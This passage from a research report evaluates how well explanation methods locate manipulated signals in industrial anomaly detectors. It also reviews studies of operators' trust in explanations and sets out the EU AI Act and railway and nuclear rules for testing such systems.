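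Fung and colleagues then moved the window so that it began exactly when the manipulation began. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, or from about 13th to 6th place among 51 signals. It improved as much for the other two networks, making LEMNA the best single method for all three. Ranking by raw errors worked slightly better than before for the CNN and slightly worse for the others.

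An operator could not use this window during an attack, because the researchers took its starting time from the record of the experiment. A working detector registers only when its score crosses the threshold, which for the analyser was more than 100 seconds too late. Fung and colleagues suggest computing attributions afterwards from the plant's data archive, where an engineer can try several starting times. But each may produce a different ranking, and the engineer has to decide which to believe.

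When Fung and colleagues supplied the correct starting time, LEMNA located manipulations that the CNN had missed about as well as those it had detected, with AvgRanks of 0.106 and 0.112 respectively. Raw errors did far worse on the missed manipulations, at 0.334. After an overflow that raised no alarm, an investigator could therefore still use the detector and archived data to help locate the manipulation, provided somebody had noticed the overflow and knew roughly when it began.

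### On/off valves, combined scores and patient attackers

Even with the window in the ideal position, success depended on the type of device. For the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.034 (about 2nd of 51 signals) for actuators with a continuous range of settings, 0.085 (about 4th) for sensors and 0.291 (about 15th) for on/off actuators. Fung and colleagues think the cause is that attribution methods treat the state of an on/off valve as a continuous number, although the valve can only be open or closed.

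Some of the gap may come from differences between the plants. The continuous actuators are mostly in the simulated chemical process, where every manipulation affected a single device. The on/off actuators are in the water plants, where some attacks affected several devices. Attacks on several devices are harder to locate, with an AvgRank for LEMNA on the CNN of 0.252, compared with 0.070 for attacks on one device. More than half of the 156 manipulations are simulated, so results at a real waterworks would probably be worse than the overall average.

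Because raw errors work better early in an attack and attribution methods work better on actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They bring the raw error, the saliency map and the LEMNA score to a common scale. For a sensor, they add up the three numbers. For an actuator, they multiply the saliency and LEMNA scores by a weight β before adding:

score = raw error + β × saliency + β × LEMNA

Suppose a level sensor has scaled scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and a valve has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. A plain sum ranks the sensor first, with 0.8 against the valve's 0.6. With β = 2.5, the valve's score becomes 0.1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.35, and it ranks first.

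The combined score had a better AvgRank than any single method at most time steps, both with the ideal window and after a real alarm. It did best with β = 2.5, between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues chose this setting using the same attacks they evaluated it on, so it may not hold for another plant. However, some weight above 1 was best for every dataset at both timings, so the benefit of a weight above 1 is more credible than the exact value of 2.5. In a small survey in the same study, operators expected a list of this quality to be moderately useful.

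An intruder can also choose a manipulation that is hard to locate. Most attacks in the public datasets replace a reading with a constant value. In the chemical simulator, Fung and colleagues compared this with adding a fixed amount to the true reading, which preserves its natural noise, and with a slow ramp that starts from the true value. They report five cases in which all three networks detected all three versions. For the CNN, the average delay before the alarm rose from 200 seconds with a constant to 694 with an added amount and 1,232 with a ramp. LEMNA's AvgRank rose from 0.117 to 0.423 and then 0.551, which is no better than a random order. Raw errors remained much more accurate, at 0.075, 0.140 and 0.147. Five cases are few, but they are a reason not to choose an explanation method by its average on public attacks, since a patient intruder would not copy those.

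### Later comparisons

Avdalović and colleagues, who replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a factorization machine, adopted AvgRank and much of the same set-up. They averaged each signal's attribution over the 50 steps after the alarm. Their SWaT results look quite different beside those from WADI:

| Method | AvgRank, all SWaT attacks | Ranked first, SWaT | AvgRank, WADI attacks on one device | Ranked first, WADI |
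|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.291 | 6% | 0.154 | 71% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 6% | 0.117 | 70% |
| Factorization machine (equal weights) | 0.341 | 7% | 0.123 | 53% |

With the same type of detector, SHAP located the manipulated device at the first attempt in 6% of cases on SWaT and 71% on WADI. AvgRank differs by at most 0.05 between methods on either plant, but by at least 0.13 between the plants for every method. The WADI figures leave out attacks on several devices and cover no more than 15 attacks, so they make all the methods look better than they are. A vendor who reports only WADI results could truthfully claim a success rate more than ten times what the same product would achieve on SWaT.

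Some newer methods try to separate causes from effects by using the plant's structure. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) works through one SWaT incident, in which an attacker compromises the level sensor of the feed tank. The resulting overflow changes downstream signals, which the method is meant to treat as effects. One incident is not enough to show how often this works.

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports much better results for a model that represents which signals influence which others, and after what delay. The model ranked the main cause first in 78.4% of cases, compared with 48.7% for integrated gradients, the best of the older methods tested. Even 48.7% is higher than any figure in Fung and colleagues' table of raw errors, so the detectors or the scoring rules must have differed. Only the gap between the two methods is therefore informative, and independent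 researchers need to confirm it. A causal model also adds a source of error, because a missing or reversed connection would lead it to the wrong device.

Mishra and colleagues question whether a ranking at a single moment is the right thing to measure. They add a score for how soon a manipulated sensor enters the list of top candidates and another for how long at least one stays there. In a 600-second attack, a sensor that enters the list after 60 seconds scores 1 − 60/600 = 0.9 for speed. If it is on the list for only 300 seconds in total, it scores 0.5 for persistence. The harmonic mean of the two is about 0.64, lower than the ordinary average of 0.7, so a high speed score cannot fully make up for low persistence. Penalizing low persistence suits a control room, where a technician may already be on the way to the first device when the list changes.

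### When the explanation is right and the location is wrong

An explanation can point to the wrong signal and still describe the model correctly. Suppose an intruder falsifies the tank's level reading, and the operators respond by starting the pump at three in the afternoon. The pump model has learned to rely on the time of day and ignores the level, so it raises an alarm because the pump never starts at that hour. A faithful attribution gives all the weight to the time of day, which AvgRank counts as a failure because the manipulated signal is the level. Replacing the explanation method would not help here, because the model learned the wrong relation and needs retraining.

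An unfaithful explanation could get a perfect score in the same case if it simply named the most unusual reading and that happened to be the false level. A faithful explanation of a sound model can also identify the wrong location, for example if the alarm comes so late that the plant's reactions did raise the anomaly score.

Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, using a simulated mill that thins steel strip between four pairs of rollers. They generated 20,000 records of 42 variables, and 3% of the records contained one of four faults, such as a worn bearing or a weak motor. They combined eight detectors with SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, each in two settings.

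To measure faithfulness, Jakubowski and colleagues replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with typical values and recorded how much the anomaly score changed. They did this 100 times for each explanation and calculated how closely the changes followed the sum of the replaced variables' attributions. SHAP did best with every detector, and counterfactuals usually did worst. The measure favours SHAP somewhat, because SHAP also computes its attributions by replacing inputs with typical values.

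The study did not measure whether the explanations identified the faulty part, although the simulation would have made this possible. Encouragingly, a motor fault affected only one variable, and SHAP's explanations of the best detectors for these faults often concentrated on few variables. Those detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. The better one found 89% of the 37 motor faults. An isolation forest detector found none, so even a faithful explanation of its scores would not have helped a technician find a weak motor.

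A model can also learn relations that later stop holding. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors on SWaT, using a score like the tank's that also allows for correlations between the errors. They set a threshold that 1% of the normal training data exceeded. In later normal operation, between 78% and 80% of the readings exceeded it for four of the detectors, compared with 1.3% for the fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal data.

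With one of those four detectors, an attribution could explain an alarm faithfully and still send a technician to a healthy sensor, because the detector's baseline for normal operation is out of date. The obvious repair is to recalculate the detector's usual errors from recent data without changing the prediction model. Shi and colleagues tried this on 15 combinations of detector and plant. Their screening rule recommended an update for seven, and four of these then separated attacks from normal operation better. The eight for which it did not recommend an update all got worse. GeCo's AUC on SWaT fell from 0.887 to about 0.52, which is close to random guessing. One danger is that the recent data include a long attack, which then becomes part of the baseline.

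When an explanation names the wrong device, an engineer can start by changing the named input. If the alarm score hardly changes, the explanation is probably unfaithful. If the score does change, the engineer can check whether recent normal operation also produces high scores, which would point to an outdated reference. If those scores are not high, the engineer can compare the relation the model relies on with the physics of the plant, and then repeat the attribution with an earlier window.

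### Alarm reports written by language models

Language models can turn a ranking of signals into a readable report, but readability makes a wrong location more convincing. Dutta (2025) built such a system for SWaT in *AXIS*, a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow. An LSTM detector raises the alarm, and the combined score with β = 2.5 selects the most suspicious device. The software then retrieves matching passages from the plant's documentation and from MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attack techniques. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, uses these passages and a statistical summary of the readings to write about likely causes, the consequences and possible countermeasures.

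For the main test, Dutta selected eight attacks for which the combined score had already found the right device. The reports averaged 5 for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 6, compared with 3.5 for a simpler version that did not filter the documents. These scores measure how well the system writes about a correct location, not how often the location is correct.

Dutta examined the other situation with another attack, in which the attacker manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT402 and AIT502, to cause an overdose. The combined score wrongly ranked a third sensor, AIT201, highest. From this input, the language model wrote a confident report about a minor disturbance in the water's conductivity and missed the attack. A more capable language model might have expressed more doubt, but it could not have described the overdose either, because the input contained nothing about the two manipulated sensors.

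When Dutta supplied the three highest-ranked sensors instead of one, the report correctly described the changes in AIT402 and AIT502 as large and the change in AIT201 as minor. But a longer list helps only if it includes the manipulated device. With the three networks that Fung and colleagues tested, ranking by raw error left that device out of the top ten about 30% of the time.

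## What operators and engineers do with explanations

How useful a ranking of signals or a heat map is depends on who reads it and why. At the waterworks, four people might want an explanation of the tank's detector:

| Person | What they must find out | Time | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer debugging the model | Which relations it has learned, and whether they match the tank | Days or weeks | Further runs, physics, retraining |
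| Auditor approving it | Whether the evidence shows that it performs its specified function | Days | Mostly tests and documents from the developer |
| Operator handling an alarm | Whether something is wrong at the tank, and what to do | Minutes | Other instruments, a colleague who can go and look |
| Investigator after an incident | When it began, and why the detector reacted or stayed silent | Weeks | Archived readings, the known outcome |

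The times are approximate, but an operator has little time at any plant, since a frozen level reading can make a tank overflow within minutes. Developers and auditors look directly for hidden errors, and an investigator may find one if it contributed to the incident. An operator mainly wants to know what is happening in the tank and treats the detector as one more instrument.

*From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, a trade guide in Processing Magazine, lists four things an operator should learn from an alarm: what is abnormal, what to do about it, how quickly to act, and what happens if they don't. An attribution helps with the first at most. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that monitor and assist workers, data scientists can interpret SHAP and LIME scores, but factory staff can rarely act on them. Its example is a fatigue monitor that lists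 chest-sensor movement and maximum heart rate as the main signs of tiredness, but a supervisor cannot tell from these whether the worker needs a break.

Operators want help with diagnosis. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems and found that they often struggle with tasks after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. According to the interviews, few plants use AI for this work because they collect too little data and practitioners have little trust in vendors' technology. A poster by the same group, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists regulatory requirements as another obstacle. The researchers suggest pilot projects in which practitioners can try a model and see how it works.

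### Performance, trust and error detection

Studies of explanations may measure task performance, trust or error detection. Task performance is how often a person working with a model reaches the right decision. Trust is how willing the person is to rely on the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Error detection is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person notices.

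Operators' accuracy and trust in a model can rise while their detection of its errors falls. Suppose a model assesses 100 alarms and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every assessment is right 90 times. A more suspicious operator overrules 8 of the 10 wrong assessments, but also 20 of the 90 right ones, and is right only 78 times. The first operator is right more often and probably trusts the model more, but would never discover an error.

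One way to separate them is to record people's decisions before and after they see the model's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which compares two ways of explaining attacks on drones to operators, does this and measures trust separately. Researchers can calculate two ratios from such records:

- AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
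- self-reliance = right answers kept / cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

If self-reliance falls when people see an explanation, the explanation is leading them to abandon correct judgements. A plant that recorded only final decisions could miss this because the AI is usually right, so the gains from people accepting its correct advice would outweigh these losses.

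Some studies measure only what people say they would do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a language-model chat for industrial tasks and measures participants' stated willingness to rely on each system in later decisions, which is closer to trust than to error detection.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The strongest industrial evidence for explanations comes from a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Fifty-six employees had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every participant saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, with scores below 90 suggesting a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heat map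 marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Six participants ran out of time and two approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

| Average result | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
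| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The model alone reached 95.6% and found 92.9% of the defects. Workers who saw only the model's score did worse than the model alone.

The heat map helped experienced workers catch the model's errors, but its main effect was to make them less likely to overrule the model when it was right. The model's figures imply about five errors in 200 boards (two missed defects and three false alarms). On average, workers with the heat map overruled 4.8 of these errors, and workers with only the score overruled 4.3. On the 195 boards that the model judged correctly, workers with only the score wrongly overruled it about 13 times, and workers with the heat map about 3 times.

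Error detection was high even without the heat map, probably because the workers could see the board. If the heat map marked a component, they could compare it with the faultless one. An operator in a control room can't check the water level that way if the level sensor itself is in doubt. The workers also didn't have to find a hidden error, which requires recognising a pattern behind several wrong outputs. In addition, 14% of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see, so they may have been more alert than on an ordinary shift. Senoner and colleagues point out that this affected both groups equally. The comparison between the groups therefore still holds, but the absolute figures may be too high.

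In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heat map raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's wrong outputs, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. This model also made about five errors, so the difference amounts to a third of an X-ray per radiologist and could be chance. Performance improved because the radiologists followed 82.1% of the correct outputs instead of 72.4%. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations help experts overrule wrong outputs, but only the factory experiment supports this.

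One test for excessive reliance in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* is whether people accept advice more often than it is correct. Radiologists with heat maps accepted about 79% of the model's outputs, and about 90% of all its outputs were correct. By this test they relied on the model too little, yet they accepted half of its mistakes, which the overall acceptance rate would not have revealed.

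### What practitioners expect from a list of signals

The study that compared attribution methods on 156 manipulations also included a survey of seven practitioners. The researchers showed them the signals that a detector might list during an attack on SWaT, and asked how useful the list would be, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They varied the number of signals and the risk that the list would leave out the manipulated one. The percentages in brackets are these risks:

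| Signals shown | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 signals in the survey's version of SWaT scored only 2.43, even though it was certain to include the right one. Practitioners apparently want a shorter list, but only if they can depend on it. The survey's high risks of omitting the right signal are close to those of ranking by raw prediction error on SWaT with one of the detectors, and its medium risks are close to those of the best combined score. With existing methods, then, only the list of 20 signals scored above 3 ("moderately useful"), and the ratings above 4 are for a method that the study did not have.

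The participants may also have judged each risk against the other risks offered for the same list. A 10% risk scored 4.14 for a list of five signals, where it was the lowest option, and 3.14 for a list of 20, where it was in the middle. The longer list takes more work to check, which could also explain the difference.

Seven participants are too few to show much. If one participant changes one rating by one point, the average moves by 0.14, which is the gap between 4.14 and 4.29. The difference between 1.57 and 4.29 for ten signals is more solid, since it amounts to 19 rating points in total, from at least five people. But even a unanimous answer would be weak evidence about operators in general. If 35% of all operators disagreed with a statement, seven chosen at random would still all agree with it about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The researchers recruited these seven with flyers and LinkedIn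 messages rather than at random, and the group included a consultant, a chief information security officer and a supervisor of ground control for unmanned vehicles. The participants rated hypothetical lists, so the survey measured how useful they expected the lists to be, not whether the lists would help anyone find the cause sooner.

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, a study at the Boxberg power plant, has similar limits. In September 2023, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues showed the EXPLAIN project's dashboard to operators and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part of the dashboard on a scale from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). Their favourite was a ring-shaped chart of how much each signal contributed to the anomaly, because it suggests where to send a field operator. Experienced staff could read the sensor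 codes on the chart, but young field operators might not, so the researchers later added software that decodes them.

The chart uses raw errors, which usually did not rank the manipulated signal first in the comparison of 156 manipulations. The Boxberg detector may do better or worse, but the interviews don't show which, because they measured perceived helpfulness and nobody checked whether the operators found the right component with the chart.

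### When people overlook what they are shown

A person can also miss an error while looking at a perfectly faithful explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people without special training used a linear model to help estimate New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same prediction for each apartment.

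Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than other participants did. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's price for them was much too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

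These coefficients are the model's own calculation, so the explanation must have been faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload kept people who were busy with the coefficients from noticing the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. When participants had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those who were shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Warnings also mattered in the 2022 user study of unknown shortcuts. But a warning about the specific apartment already gives people much of the information that the explanation was supposed to provide.

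The participants had no professional knowledge of apartments and little at stake, so an engineer might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study from 2020, tested people closer to the developer's role. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, and five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. Kaur and colleagues had planted four problems in the inputs:

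| Planted problem | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Some missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Together, the participants found the data problems in 11 of a possible 44 cases, even though the questions directed them to the affected inputs. By contrast, ten participants recognised the problem when asked outright whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work well. Plant data contain problems similar to those in the affected inputs, such as gaps in a recording that engineers have filled or a level sensor that appears under two names after a replacement.

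Kaur and colleagues also found that participants leaned towards deploying the model even though they had noticed suspicious features. This happened even with manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often among experienced data scientists. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers again found that people trusted the tools too much and misused them. The study measured error detection directly, but it had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped, made no difference or did harm. Experience may matter because it changes how people use explanations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts.

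*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation of an AI's answer without checking its facts or logic. It proposes giving such explanations only when a user's trust is low, to keep people from rejecting good advice. For an alarm report like the one that missed the overdose at SWaT, this would mean withholding the written explanation from operators who already believe the detector. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study outside industry, found that visual explanations only slightly improved people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, and that showing the AI's confidence helped more.

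### From seeing the factors to recognising the error

The security argument for explanations depends on people recognising an error when they see what influenced an output. None of these studies tested this with a hidden error in a plant's model, but they show several points at which recognition can fail.

An explanation helps only if someone reads it. Three of the industrial employees interviewed for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) received e-mails about possible anomalies but ignored them after too many false alarms. They would miss any explanation attached to such an e-mail. Operators also tend to see explanations only when there is an alarm, so they never see one for an error that suppresses alarms, such as the blind hour.

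Whoever reads an explanation also needs something to compare it with. The Siemens workers had a picture of a faultless board, which may have made much of their expertise unnecessary. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. No such reference exists for what a detector should have learned. The Boxberg dashboard plots the expected course of a signal next to the actual one, but the expected course comes from the detector's own model. If the tank's valve had stuck for twenty seconds every time it opened while engineers recorded the training data, the expected curve would include the delay, and a sticking valve would look normal.

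A reader who notices something odd may also blame the plant instead of the model. If the pump model raises an alarm and the explanation gives the time of day as the reason, the operator may correctly conclude that the pump has started outside its usual hours, dismiss the alarm and never suspect that the model does not use the water level. A developer who compares many such explanations is much more likely to notice this flaw, as is an investigator who already knows that the model raised no alarm when the pump ran against a full tank.

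Operators' feedback can introduce errors into the detector. The Boxberg dashboard has buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly, and Dix and colleagues want to retrain the detector on the responses. The operators worried that some colleagues would reject everything, so real anomalies would count as false alarms and the dashboard would stop showing them. An intruder might exploit the same weakness by causing harmless disturbances every night until the operators rejected them out of habit. After retraining, the detector would accept those disturbances as normal, and the intruder could use them as cover for an attack.

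## What an explainability requirement would demand

An explainability requirement must be testable. For example, it could require that the manipulated signal be among the five signals shown in the explanation for at least 90% of injected faults. An injected fault is a false reading or a wrong valve position that testers introduce on purpose, so they know which signal they manipulated and can count how often the explanation includes it. "The model shall be explainable" is too vague to test, because a vendor and a buyer could disagree about whether any given heat map satisfies it.

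*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance of 3 December 2025 from CISA, BSI and their partners, includes both measurable and vague conditions in its fictional example of a generator. Data collection may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth, and downtime should fall by 25%. The condition closest to explanation, that erroneous alarms are rare and "provide context", has no number or test.

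### Twenty-nine trials without a miss

Suppose a waterworks writes the 90% condition into its contract for a detector that covers all its tanks and pumps. Testers inject 29 faults, and the manipulated signal is among the five shown every time. If the true rate were only 90%, the probability of 29 successes in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

and it would be smaller still for any lower rate. A system that falls short of 90% therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what it means to support the condition at 95% confidence. Twenty-eight trials would not be enough, because 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052. For a required rate p, the number of trials n has to satisfy pⁿ ≤ 0.05:

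| Required rate | Trials needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Good systems can easily fail the test. One with a true rate of 95% would complete 29 trials without a miss only 23% of the time. Testers can allow one miss in 46 trials, which raises that system's chance of passing to 32%, or two misses in 61 trials. They have to choose the number of trials and allowed misses beforehand. A vendor whose system has a true rate of exactly 90%, and who may repeat the 29 trials up to ten times, has a 38% chance of passing at least once.

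Current methods would almost certainly fail. In the comparison of 156 manipulations, ranking by raw error put the manipulated signal in the top ten about 70% of the time for the three neural networks. Even if the contract allowed ten signals instead of five, a system with that rate would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of passing.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so twenty-nine windows cut from one long attack count as one trial because they are nearly identical. Testers should draw the faults at random from a written list of devices, fault types, fault sizes and operating states, because the result holds only for faults like those on the list. A test that injects only frozen readings gives no evidence about slow ramps, which are much harder to locate.

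Faults that raise no alarm have to count as misses. A contract requirement worded "in at least 90% of alarms" would leave them out, and a detector could improve its score by raising no alarm in difficult cases.

Even a well-drafted requirement for an average detection rate can pass a detector with a dangerous flaw. The detector with the blind hour misses a frozen level reading between two and three in the morning. If it has no other flaw and the faults occur at random times, it detects 23 out of 24 on average, or about 96%. It meets the 90% condition and has a 29% chance of passing 29 trials without a miss. An intruder who knows about the blind hour will succeed every time. A security requirement therefore has to set the rate for each operating condition separately. Running 29 trials for every hour of the day takes 696 trials, which is feasible if software inserts the faults into archived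 readings. Whoever writes the requirement still has to decide to include the hour of the day as a condition.

Locating a fault is also only one purpose of an explanation. A program that merely names the most unusual reading might pass this test without describing the model at all. Other purposes need other conditions, and the percentages here are examples:

| Purpose of the explanation | A condition that testers can check |
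|---|---|
| Locating a fault | In at least 90% of injected faults, the manipulated signal is among the five shown |
| Describing the model | In at least 90% of alarms, replacing the top-ranked input with a normal value lowers the score more than replacing another input chosen at random |
| Revealing hidden errors | Engineers find the error in at least 80% of models with a planted error, and flag at most 20% of sound models |

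Only the condition in the last row tests the security argument directly. To support it at 95% confidence, engineers must flag all of 14 faulty models and none of 14 sound ones, without knowing which are which. The test also needs several teams, because engineers who have just found a wrong unit in one model will look for a wrong unit in the next. This would be expensive for a single waterworks, but less so for a vendor with fifty customers.

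### Legal duties and official advice

The joint guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements, according to its disclaimer. CISA and its partners suggest explanation tools and readable models, and they want operators to ask for clear documentation of how a model reaches its outputs.

They are more specific about testing. A plant should start on test equipment, move to a realistic system outside production with real hardware attached, and only then test the model in production. It should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. Such a threshold is easy to turn into a checkable requirement, for example "after more than 20 false alarms in a day, the plant reverts to fixed limits".

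Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the companies using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under that article, providers must also address weaknesses such as poisoned training data and model flaws, where appropriate. The provision on model flaws comes closest to the argument about hidden errors.

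None of the three articles sets a rate or prescribes a method of explanation. *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024), a report on AI in nuclear plants for the German environment ministry, notes that the Act contains no explicit procedure for qualifying a system, although engineers could derive one from it. According to the report's summary, tests must use metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has fixed in advance. A provider could meet this requirement with the 29 trials or with a test unrelated to explanations.

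The purpose of the tank's detector determines whether these duties apply to it. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the version adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The recitals, which guide the interpretation of the Act, give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example and exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that warns of overflows could therefore fall under Articles 13 to 15, but the same detector sold only for spotting intruders would not, because the legal demand for explanations is based on safety.

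No plant has to comply with these articles yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines and their safety components. An outside body has to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, though the wording leaves it open to dispute whether this includes models that stop learning before delivery. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour evolves in this way has to give its operators a comprehensible explanation of what it will do and why. This protects a person standing next to a robot arm, but it does not show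 an engineer what the arm's model has learned. Control systems also have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers of machines with AI need to read the regulation together with the amended AI Act to see which duties apply.

Technical standards add little on explanations. IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems, covers matters such as access control, secure development and security testing, but does not require anyone to explain a learned model. It does require that a system be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing safety standards can cover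 it, and discusses explainability as one property among several. A technical report sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC set out to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440.

Part 3 of DIN SPEC 92001, a specification of quality requirements for AI from the German standards institute DIN, covers explainability. A DIN SPEC requires less consensus than a full standard and is binding only if a contract or law refers to it. CISA and its partners note more generally that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, not OT.

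### Proving that a model has learned the right thing

The strictest demand for explanations comes from older safety standards that do not mention AI. TU Chemnitz's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des WIR!-Projekts KI-bezogene Test- und Zulassungsmethoden (SRCC-KI)*, the final report of a 2020–2022 project, examined how AI could gain approval under the European standards for railway safety. For ordinary software, engineers trace every requirement through the design to the code that fulfils it, then test the result. In a learned model, training replaces the coding, so engineers cannot trace a requirement to a specific line of code.

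The project concluded that a developer would need to prove by analysis that the software has learned the right thing, and by testing that it meets all its requirements. Good test results do not replace the analysis. At least on this reading, the standards already imply an explainability requirement, but the project found no way to fulfil it. It left open how anyone could infer from a network's parameters what the network has learned.

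The tolerable failure rates are too low to rely on tests alone. For a camera system that detects obstacles on the track, one of the project's examples, TU Chemnitz derives a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. That is about 342 years for one train running day and night, or about three and a half years for a hundred trains.

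A second example is a system that uses vibrations in a glass-fibre cable to determine where a train is and whether it is complete. If another safety system checks the result, the tolerable rate is one failure in a hundred million hours. If the AI has to provide all the protection, the rate is one in a billion, and a hundred trains would need about 3,400 years to demonstrate it. An independent safeguard therefore allows the AI to fail ten times as often.

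Hidden errors make the problem worse because they appear only under certain conditions, so three million hours without snow provide no evidence of how a system behaves in snow. Railway standards therefore deal with systematic errors mainly by requiring documentation, analysis, tests and independent checks during development. They require more of these measures for higher safety levels.

Nuclear rules lead to similar difficulties. Gebhardt and colleagues checked whether German requirements for the software of nuclear safety systems could apply to AI. One requirement is that software be simple in structure and limited to the functions it needs. Common neural network libraries, such as Keras and PyTorch, do not meet it because they contain far more than any one application uses. A developer could solve that by writing a reduced library and testing each component, but those tests would not show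 how the trained model behaves, because its behaviour comes from its training data.

The two reports disagree about whether tests of a learned model are repeatable. Gebhardt and colleagues warn that repeated runs under identical conditions may not give identical results. According to TU Chemnitz's railway project, a model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, like other software. This is true of a fixed model without deliberate randomness, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A waterworks that retrains its detector every year would still have to repeat the 29 trials each time. If the detector kept learning in service, it would never have a valid test result.

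### Readable models and their critics

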